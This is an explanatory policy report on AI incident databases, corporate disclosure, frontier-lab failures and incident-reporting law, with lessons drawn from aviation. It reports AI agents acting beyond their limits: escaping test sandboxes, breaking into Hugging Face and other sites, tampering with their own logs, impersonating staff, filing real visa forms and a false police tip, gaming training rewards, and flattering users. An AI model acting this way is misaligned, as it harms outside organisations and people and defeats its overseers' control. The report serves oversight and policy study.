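Two studies used the databases to check another kind of compulsory report. Companies listed on American stock markets must tell investors about risks and events that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) examined how often these disclosures mention AI incidents that were already public. They linked 307 AIID incidents to 21 companies and searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after each incident.

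| Most specific disclosure in the filings | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| A lawsuit or other legal consequence, without a specific account of the incident | 3 |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

The specific disclosures mostly concerned financial losses or legal action. They included losses of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and about $478 million from General Motors' Cruise. To check their search, the researchers read every relevant filing in full for 40 of the incidents without a specific disclosure, and found no specific disclosures that it had missed.

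These results don't show that companies broke the law. An incident can harm someone without being important to investors in a company the size of Alphabet, and Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft together accounted for 238 of the 307 incidents. Companies may also have told a regulator or the public about an incident in some other way.

Allmendinger and colleagues examined whether companies had warned investors about the relevant type of risk before an incident happened. They used language models to sort incidents and passages from filings into 24 types of risk, and checked samples against human judgements. They had filings from both before and after the event for 1,901 incidents. In half of these, the company didn't mention the type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing.

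Companies disclosed the type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 4 of 169 incidents involving harm to society, such as disinformation, surveillance or damage to the news media. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk behind an incident in which its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type behind a change to its search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

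Companies have become more likely to mention the right type of risk, with the share of incidents that had no matching disclosure falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But a match can be very loose. Chincholikar and Chawla found that only 84 of their 278 general passages matched both the technology and the harm. Companies had disclosed the risk type both before and after 845 of the incidents. In 88% of those cases, the next filing left the passage unchanged or revised it only in general terms.

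Most of these passages would therefore have read much the same if the incident had never happened, so they are poor evidence of whether a product is dangerous. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases (1.7%), close to the 1.3% that Chincholikar and Chawla found. The two results are not fully independent because both studies used the AIID.

### Whether a database has raised the first alarm

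A single database entry can rarely be the first warning to reach someone able to act, because an editor or a program creates it from something already published. The AIID's editors prefer to base an entry on a primary document, such as a recall notice or court filing, in which case an authority already knows about the event. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) adds that entries can take days, weeks or months to appear. When an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car passing a school bus, the federal road-safety regulator could open an investigation without waiting for a database to record it. The most likely exception is a first-hand social media post, which an authority might have missed. The AIID accepts such posts when there is no other direct evidence.

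A database could also detect a risk by connecting events that nobody had considered together. A judge who finds invented citations in a court filing may think one lawyer was careless, while a reader of the AIID can see the same mistake at many firms. Atherton and McGregor's guide even has a standard title for these incidents. If a regulator of lawyers noticed the pattern in the AIID and wrote a new rule, the database would have detected a risk that the individual news stories had not.

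But none of the studies of these databases discussed here documents a fix, recall or rule that began this way. Allmendinger and colleagues give three examples of companies that changed a product after an incident, and they attribute the changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars, Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook after a $650 million privacy settlement, and Snap added safeguards to its My AI chatbot.

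Such a case may still exist, because none of these researchers set out to trace fixes back to a database. It would also be easy to miss, since an engineer might read several entries and change a design without telling anyone why. The AIID records recalls, fines and other responses to an incident, but these records don't show whether anyone acted because of the database.

### The maintainers' case

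The people who run the AI Incident Database (AIID) mainly want to prevent repeated failures. They modelled it partly on the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, which lets security teams refer to the same flaw by the same number. Its website also draws a comparison with aviation, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly because the industry keeps examining its own failures.

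The comparison with aviation works better for recording failures than for explaining them. Crash investigators can examine wreckage and flight recorders, whereas editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) work from published accounts and don't verify every claim. An entry may show that a chatbot gave dangerous advice without showing whether the cause was the model, the company's instructions to it or the user's attempts to get around its safeguards.

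McGregor (2026), the AIID's director, argues in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that companies need catalogues of accidents and malfunctions to make better products. But collecting this information is politically difficult because safety data can also matter in a product liability case. He suggests that governments have their own reason to collect it, since they use many AI systems. Public databases avoid part of the problem because they can record an incident without the company's permission.

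Publicity may also push companies to improve. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study in which injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include safety records in their financial filings, and another in which AI companies narrowed gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit published them. But those improvements followed compulsory disclosure and a systematic test. A database of news stories is less complete, and a company can more easily dismiss a high count as a result of its fame.

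### Harms that rarely become entries

The AIID's requirement for a specific event limits speculation, but it also excludes some serious harms, such as slow dependence on a chatbot. Jiao and colleagues describe a fourteen-year-old who spent months in a relationship with a Character.AI persona and then died by suicide. They classified the harm as loss of life and recorded the dependence only as part of the failure that led to it. If the boy had lived but gradually withdrawn from his friends, there might have been no event with a specific date and no article to submit.

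Diffuse discrimination is also difficult to record. The AIID classifies a study that finds a pattern without identifying individual cases as an issue, not an incident. The test in which an advocacy group requested loan quotes from Upstart for an invented borrower would probably be an issue too, even if real borrowers were paying more for the same reason. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No applicant can afford a lawsuit, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the problem.

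Failures inside companies are even less visible to the public. The AIID normally excludes errors that stay within testing or private drafts, and it can't include incidents that companies keep secret. Its near-miss rule also excludes most cases in which a built-in safeguard worked. Those cases could be useful warnings, because a safeguard that is needed every day will probably fail at some point.

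A harm can also become so common that news outlets stop covering it, as may happen with fake nude images at schools. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and platform data for harms that are very common, such as sexual deepfakes, or too private for people to report.

Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events are likely to be overrepresented. They warn that a lack of entries is not evidence that a country or industry has had no incidents, and that researchers should not compare companies' safety by incident counts without a suitable denominator.

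### Dividing incidents by usage

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in work led by an AI insurance company, tried to measure generative AI incidents relative to usage, much like road deaths per mile driven. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, they built one index of incidents and another of usage, setting each to 1 in 2023.

The incident index averages four measures: AIID entries, lawsuits, OpenAI's moderation figures and reports, and similar figures from Anthropic. The usage index averages the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models process, and businesses' spending on AI models, with spending given double weight. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. Incidents per unit of usage had therefore fallen to about 20% of the 2023 level (3.77/19.26).

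Trout and colleagues repeated the calculation without one or two of the measures at a time, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. It rose only when they removed both AIID entries and lawsuits, which left company figures with large gaps for 2023. This is good evidence that the fall doesn't depend on any single measure. But removing measures this way can't correct a bias that several of them share.

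The most important such bias is that news coverage and lawsuits probably don't keep pace with usage. Newspapers have limited space, and a chatbot error that was news in 2023 may be too familiar to print in 2025. If harm per use had stayed the same while the share of harms that reached the index fell to a fifth of its earlier level, the ratio would have dropped by the same 80%. Trout and colleagues themselves suspect that growing underreporting outweighs the effect of greater media attention on the AIID's numbers.

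Their narrower comparisons also show falling ratios. AIID entries roughly doubled from 2023 to 2025 while business spending on AI models grew 25-fold, so the ratio of entries to spending fell by 91%. The only comparison that takes both figures from one company shows a much smaller improvement. OpenAI's moderation figures rose 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while messages to ChatGPT rose 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about 12%. Neither ratio measures the actual rate of harm. Moderation figures include harm that OpenAI prevented, and they rise when the company gets better at finding abuse, so the real improvement may have been larger.

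The index also treats minor and severe incidents alike. Trout and colleagues note that the worst known cases went from a chatbot inventing a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Average harm per use could fall while the risk of a disaster rises, and an insurer needs to know about both.

Measuring one type of harm at a time avoids some of these problems. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides the number of AIID incidents involving self-driving cars by miles driven in California. For deepfakes, it estimates how widely people use the software from how many programmers have bookmarked it on the code-sharing site GitHub. It also adjusts for reporting delays and uses Google search trends to separate changes in public attention from changes in risk.

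These denominators vary in quality. Miles driven measure exposure directly, although California's old annual reports left out commercial trips. GitHub bookmarks measure programmers' interest, but a popular program could produce ten deepfakes or ten million. McGregor told a US government workshop in May 2026 that such estimates were possible but "super hard".

Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams but could not tell whether either was becoming more harmful per use, because attackers don't publish how often they try and failed attempts usually go unreported. For chatbots and self-harm, they could reach a tentative answer using OpenAI's figures. The incident databases had almost no effect on that answer, since a handful of recorded cases can't narrow a range that runs into the millions.

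## Frontier AI failures and who noticed them first

Most failures inside the companies that build the most capable AI models never reach a public database, but since 2025 these companies have published accounts of several. Some of these affected products that people used every day. Others happened during tests that accidentally became live trials because the models acted on real websites and computer systems.

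### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter its users. The updated model praised bad ideas and encouraged people's doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI ran its standard evaluations on the update and then an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with other users'. The results looked good, and the people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that measured flattery, and it released the update because of the users' reactions. In an account published on 2 May, OpenAI said the release was the wrong decision.

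The A/B test was a weak check because it measured whether users were pleased, which was much the same thing OpenAI had trained the model to achieve. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Penda Health's clinics had a similar problem, since patients who got inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere.

Testers noticed a problem with OpenAI's update before the launch, but they had only an impression, and the numbers were favourable. Users complained publicly within days of the launch. OpenAI later told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had rolled back the update in response to "our finding" that the model was too flattering, which gives the users little credit.

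No law required OpenAI to report any of this. The company said it would start testing for flattery before launches and would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics looked good.

### Three bugs in Claude

In August and early September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made its Claude models give worse answers. One sent some requests to the wrong type of server. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

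Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline users described. In its 17 September account, the company explained that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final answer can miss the problem. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations, which made it harder to examine the answers users complained about.

Users noticed first, but their complaints were hard to interpret. The routing bug began on 5 August and initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If users normally complain about 1% of answers and about 5% of misrouted ones, the bug would have raised complaints from 1% to 1.03%, which nobody would notice. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the bug much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. On the same assumptions, complaints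 would have reached 1.64%.

A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too, so some people repeatedly got poor answers while others saw nothing wrong. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one misrouted message. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's change. It released a fix for the routing bug on 4 September, a month after the bug appeared.

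Passive reporting worked here, but slowly. It would have worked faster if Anthropic had been able to match each complaint to the server that produced the answer, much as a regulator needs to know which software version was running when an incident occurred. Anthropic promised to make its evaluations more sensitive, run them continuously on the systems that serve customers, and develop better tools for investigating complaints. As with the flattering update, no regulator was entitled to a report.

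### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The timeline below combines OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

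| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees AI agents communicating and using the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A security tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity. On-call staff decide that the test can continue. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident. It makes repairs and then resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 11–13 July | The models break into Hugging Face's systems. |
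| By 15 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it publicly and says that it has told law enforcement. It does not know whose model was responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the breach affected OpenAI's own data. |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert prompts an investigation. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own tests to the breach. |
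| 21 July | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and goes public. |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in on its own within days, while OpenAI took more than a week to realise that its models were responsible. The first warning had come in late May, about eight weeks before OpenAI realised this.

A report that listed only the models' test scores would not have revealed the break-in, which according to OpenAI did not improve them. Performance in training could even be misleading. Axios reports that models were sometimes rewarded for solving tasks in ways OpenAI had not intended.

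OpenAI had other evidence, but it was scattered. The leaders who handled the July security incident didn't know about the agents' communications that another team had seen in May, so they fixed what looked like an ordinary security weakness. In Mengesha and colleagues' funnel, this was a failure of attribution and of disclosure within one company. A new warning would have helped only if it had reached someone who knew about the earlier ones.

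Hugging Face had a detailed record of the intrusion but couldn't identify the model, while OpenAI had records of its agents but didn't know they had broken into another company. Publication let OpenAI connect the two. If each company had instead reported confidentially to a different regulator, the records might have stayed unconnected for longer.

Hugging Face's first public account of the attack was useful despite its errors. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) describes how the company later corrected the length of the attack, its description of the datasets involved and its account of a third party's role. In another case, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government,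 and did so by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI locked away the internal model mainly responsible, delayed some training runs, restricted internet access during tests and expanded its monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. Most reports filed with regulators have led to much smaller changes. The public account of the breach also led California's attorney general to open an investigation and Alabama's to subpoena OpenAI.

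### One disclosure led to others

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. In three incidents, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. Anthropic urged other developers to run similar reviews. Meta also disclosed incidents that summer.

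This is the clearest case among frontier developers of one organisation's report leading another to find a failure. Anthropic already had the records, but nobody had recognised what they contained. The failures were so rare that a small audit would probably have missed them, which made reading everything worthwhile. If each of the three incidents appeared in a single run, a random 10% sample of the runs would have had a 73% chance of containing none of them.

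Outside organisations also found incidents once they looked. Researchers with no connection to OpenAI discovered that its agents had taken over a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says neither OpenAI nor the EU's AI Office had caught this. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and found that OpenAI's agents had been active there too, including making unauthorised edits (quoted in Willison, 2026).

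### Visa applications and a false murder tip

Anthropic's July review covered cybersecurity tests, but the company's models also caused problems in tests of ordinary web tasks. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's public website. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted that instead.

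The model filed one visa application in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic had therefore searched its cybersecurity records and published the results before the August applications were filed. If it had also searched the records of its other tests with internet access, it might have found the May application and prevented the rest. It later found all 20 by reviewing transcripts, and told US officials in early October.

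Nobody at the State Department seems to have raised the alarm. The department said it had processed none of the applications and that the incident had not compromised its systems. People presumably abandon visa applications all the time, so 20 more incomplete forms would not stand out.

The same disclosure covered a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates the tip to 18 July, when Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and included a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page gave none. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and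 entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

The police department's system marked the tip as spam, so investigators never received it. This prevented harm but also left the police with no reason to trace the message. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the department in early October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Test success would have been a poor measure of safety here too. A model that files a visa form may appear to have succeeded unless someone checks which website it used. Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This prevents the same accident but makes the tests less like real use, where Claude has internet access.

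### An evaluation firm and its target

Small organisations have reported failures too. In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, a firm that evaluates AI systems, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. According to *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026), the agents searched for answers on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes data on AI. They also tried to break into the site and impersonated Epoch AI's staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy and returned to the real one twice.

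Nobody was harmed, and no regulator required a report. In November, both organisations published their own accounts on the same day. Trajectory described its mistakes in detail, including a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that evaluators get consent before a test that could affect another organisation, monitor the test while it runs, and report fully afterwards.

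A pass rate would have been of little use in this test, because the task had no solution and the failure was in how the agents looked for one. The case also shows why impossible tasks deserve particular attention. In the Hugging Face incident, 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves were among the 198 (out of 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. A company could therefore watch its agents more closely whenever they keep working on a task that no model has completed.

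Neely argues that each organisation was candid because it knew the other would publish. This is plausible and fits the Cruise crash, where only the company had the crucial video. But Neely acknowledges that both organisations also had reputational reasons to be open, and two reports are too few to separate these motives. This check also depends on the other organisation noticing something. The State Department couldn't have contradicted a misleading account from Anthropic unless it knew that the visa applications came from an AI.

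### What the reporting rules required

The rules for frontier developers differ from the EU rules on high-risk AI systems such as medical software. The table below shows where they stood in early December 2026. Fischer and Presta compare the state laws, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the EU duty to report serious incidents, and the Future of Life Institute lists the deadlines in the EU's code of practice.

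| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", in most categories involving death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | In force since 1 January 2026 |
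| New York's RAISE Act | Essentially the same definition | 72 hours | New York State | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Duty in force since August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | A "serious incident" | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity; then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution | The same authorities | Voluntary; binds only companies that sign |
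| White House process | Incidents involving a developer's models, including breaches and hacks | "Immediately" | Federal officials | Demanded in October 2026; no federal statute clearly requires it |

Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI, which once opposed a stricter bill, has since asked the state to toughen its AI law.

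The threshold excludes so much because it defines harm narrowly. A catastrophic risk, for instance, is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A California State Senate press release about the bill had listed "loss of model control" among the incidents that companies would have to report, but amendments limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm (California Compute, 2025). A model can now escape its developer's control and break into another company without the incident being reportable as a loss of control, provided that nobody is hurt.

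One category in California's law requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law excludes deception in evaluations designed to elicit it, but OpenAI was testing hacking ability. The exclusion is therefore narrower than KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* suggests when it states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Outside investigators told Forlini that the agents had also tampered with logs of their own actions. The incident was arguably reportable under this category, but only if the state accepted that the deception showed that greater risk.

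Even a report that met California's threshold might not warn anyone else, because the law exempts incident reports from public records requests, according to Sidley. O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty for a large developer that breaks the law at $1 million per violation. Members of the public can also submit reports, but an outsider who discovers a breach may not know whose AI caused it, as Hugging Face's experience shows.

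The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident is broader but less clear. OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, but Fischer and Presta report that the office judged the notice insufficient and opened an investigation. They add that the Act's definition arguably doesn't cover the breach, because it caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights or serious damage to property. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) say in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but future ones may not be.

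It is also unclear whether the Act covers failures in unreleased models. The Next Web points out that the Act's duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and an internal research model was chiefly responsible for the breach. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, played a smaller part. If only released models count, a developer could have to report a minor failure in a product but not a major failure in a stronger model it is still testing.

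The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, after the breach. It can now demand corrective measures, ask a company to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The Next Web reported that the unit that uses these powers has 36 people. That limits how many cases it can investigate. Under the Commission's reporting template, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make companies a little more willing to file.

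The American federal response began after Anthropic's October disclosure. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the task force called this "not optional". The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. In early November, Hoefer still described the process as one Michael had been asked to design. Political pressure may persuade a company to report, but without a statute there is no legal definition to apply and no set penalty for not reporting.

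Voluntary federal guidance published in mid-October by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency sets a much lower threshold than any of the state laws. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator put in place, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A control near miss stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Under the guidance, companies should also keep tamper-resistant logs and analyse the causes before they restart a system.

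Under these definitions, what an OpenAI team saw in late May would probably have counted as a control incident, or at least a near miss. A report at that time could have reached the government more than six weeks before the Hugging Face breach. But a lower reporting threshold would have helped only if the person responsible for reporting had also learned what the team saw.

Shorter reporting deadlines would have made less difference than faster detection, because the deadlines in California's law start when a company discovers an incident. About ten weeks passed between the false police tip and its detection, then another one or two weeks before the police were notified. A 72-hour deadline could have shortened only the second delay.

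Even if all of these rules had been in force, they probably would not have led to a report on ChatGPT's flattery or Claude's bugs. Both problems had small effects on many people, but the legal definitions require an event that affects someone severely.

### What the published cases leave out

Publicly known failures are an unrepresentative sample, and they can exaggerate how often outsiders notice first. Suppose AI companies have 100 failures, find 80 themselves and publish 8 of those. Outsiders find the other 20, all of which become public. Outsiders would then have found 20 of the 28 publicly known failures (71%), but only 20% of all failures. The sample also leaves out failures that nobody has noticed, which could make companies look more vigilant than they are.

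Companies also decide when to disclose incidents. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Fischer and Presta report that it did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. KQED noted in July that other developers' silence doesn't mean they have had no such incidents.

Outside investigations help, but the company being investigated can limit their scope. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They stated that OpenAI had not removed any information important to their conclusions, except where their report noted otherwise. Their work added a good deal to the public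 record, including the findings that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and 700 had joined the attack.

But the investigators had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company responded. Mission Local reports that they could study events from 26 June to 13 July, while Forlini gives the period as 7 to 13 July. Both periods exclude the warning in late May and OpenAI's discovery on 20 July, so the best evidence of who at OpenAI knew what, and when, comes from OpenAI.

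Openness may also carry legal risks. Hoefer observes that a plaintiff or prosecutor can learn from a candid report exactly what a company knew and which safeguards failed. Companies with the most to lose in court may therefore publish the least, so the public cases would be milder than the hidden ones.

Most of these accounts also omit the total number of runs. Anthropic's report of three incidents in more than 141,000 cybersecurity runs is an exception, but it covers only one kind of test over one period. Without similar figures from other developers, a company that rereads all its transcripts and publishes what it finds will look more dangerous than one that never checks.

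## Reporting designs for rare and emergent harms

Other industries have spent decades trying to learn about failures that are rare or that people would rather hide. AI regulators can copy their reporting designs, and there is some evidence about which designs fail.

### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim studied nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They picked industries with well-established reporting systems, and used earlier research to identify seven choices that any such system involves. They then sorted examples from each industry by those choices:

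- whether the purpose is to learn from failures or to hold someone responsible
- who sends reports and who receives them
- whether reports cover safety, rights or security
- how close to harm an event must come before it counts
- whether the law requires reports
- whether reporters can stay anonymous
- what the recipient does with a report

Compulsory reports in these industries generally cover severe harm and go to a regulator. Systems for reporting near misses tend to be voluntary, and agencies that cannot punish anyone are well placed to run them. Several industries also have many reporting channels because no single group sees every failure. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, has at least eight voluntary programmes for groups such as pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers.

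The study can't show that any of these choices made an industry safer. Wei and Heim selected industries that already had robust systems, looked only at the United States, and did not weigh costs against benefits. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) compares AI with nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research, and argues for mandatory reports of AI threats to national security. But even if AI is as dangerous as those industries, it may need different reporting rules.

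Evidence from cybersecurity comes closer to a test. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari (2023) on state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. The laws reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies in those states did not report them even when thieves had also stolen the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. States choose their own laws, so other differences between them may explain part of the change. But the complaints came from consumers, not from the companies that had to report, so they are better evidence than a count of reports.

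### How pilots report their own mistakes

Many proposals for AI incident reporting take aviation's confidential system as their model. The FAA can fine pilots or suspend their licences, which gives pilots a reason to hide mistakes from it, so in 1975 it arranged for NASA to receive the reports instead. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains the procedure.

Suppose a pilot accidentally flies at the wrong altitude and reports it. NASA returns the part of the form with the pilot's name as a receipt, keeps no copy of it, and deletes any other details that could identify those involved. It alerts the FAA to urgent hazards and publishes its findings. The FAA does not ask for the reports and cannot use them to punish anyone.

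The FAA may still learn of the mistake in another way, for example from an air traffic controller. It can then formally find that the pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

1. The violation was accidental.
2. It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
3. The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
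4. The pilot can prove that they sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached. The protection therefore covers honest mistakes that ended safely, while investigators handle crashes.

NASA has received more than two million reports, but even a confidential system receives reports of some mistakes more often than others. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* examined 2,208 voluntary reports from commercial pilots in Europe. Confidentiality helped airlines learn, but incidents caused by poor decisions yielded especially few lessons. *Trusting the Process* (Pierobon, 2026) adds that voluntary systems depend on staff believing that a report will lead to a meaningful response.

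American railways copied the system, again with NASA receiving the reports, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim report that some of the 23 later left because they thought it was ineffective, and doubt that AI companies would be more willing to join, since they compete intensely and share little technical information. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes also rely on labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

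### Whether near-miss reports prevent accidents

American commercial aviation has become more than 40 times safer over the last several decades, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2022). Near-miss reports may have contributed, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the same period. The confidential reporting system opened to the whole country at once, so there was no comparable group of airlines without it.

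The number of reports is no better as evidence. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) cites a study of US commercial aviation by Gao and others, which found that accidents "Granger-cause" voluntary reports, meaning that past accidents help predict how many reports people will file later, beyond what past report counts predict. If a crash on an icy runway prompts 200 pilots to describe their own slides on ice, the count rises because of the accident and gives no warning of it. The 200 reports could still help prevent the next crash by showing which runways are dangerous.

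People who argue for near-miss reports often assume that minor events predict major ones. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Volunteering Information* gives one version of this idea, the Heinrich ratio: for every fatal accident there are three to five non-fatal accidents, 10 to 15 incidents and hundreds of unreported events. The ratio alone does not establish that a company with fewer minor events will have fewer deaths.

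An FAA study from the 1990s, the *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index*, found little or no statistical evidence that incidents, inspection results or enforcement actions reliably predicted which American airlines would have accidents. This is a serious problem for ranking companies by near misses, but it doesn't make individual near misses useless. Most airlines have so few accidents that even a real link would be hard to detect. An airline that fixes the problems its incidents reveal would also weaken the link, because its many reports would lead to fewer accidents.

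The ratio fails most clearly when minor and major events have different causes. For example, the number of passengers who trip on an aircraft's steps doesn't help predict whether its engines will fail. A near miss is most useful when the same failure would have caused serious harm under slightly different conditions. When a Waymo car drives past a stopped school bus, for instance, it might have hit a child if one had been crossing the road.

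### Near misses and random case reviews

People running a trial can learn from near misses, which are far more common than the harm itself. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event.

At the same ratio, a trial with 10 harmful events could produce 3,000 near misses, which would take 1,500 hours to read at half an hour each. The FDA's cancer office is an example of what can happen when most reports are uninformative. To reduce the reading, the company could count every near miss but write a full account only of new kinds and of a random sample of familiar ones. The regulator would then have the trend without 3,000 narratives.

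Near-miss reports still depend on someone noticing the near miss. Reviewing randomly selected cases avoids that dependence, and it also gives an error rate because every case has the same chance of selection. Kolomiiets used this method to check a database that combines aviation records from many countries. Software had merged 3,441 pairs of records that seemed to describe the same event. A check of 60 random pairs found no errors, but the true error rate could still have been as high as 6%, or 205 pairs.

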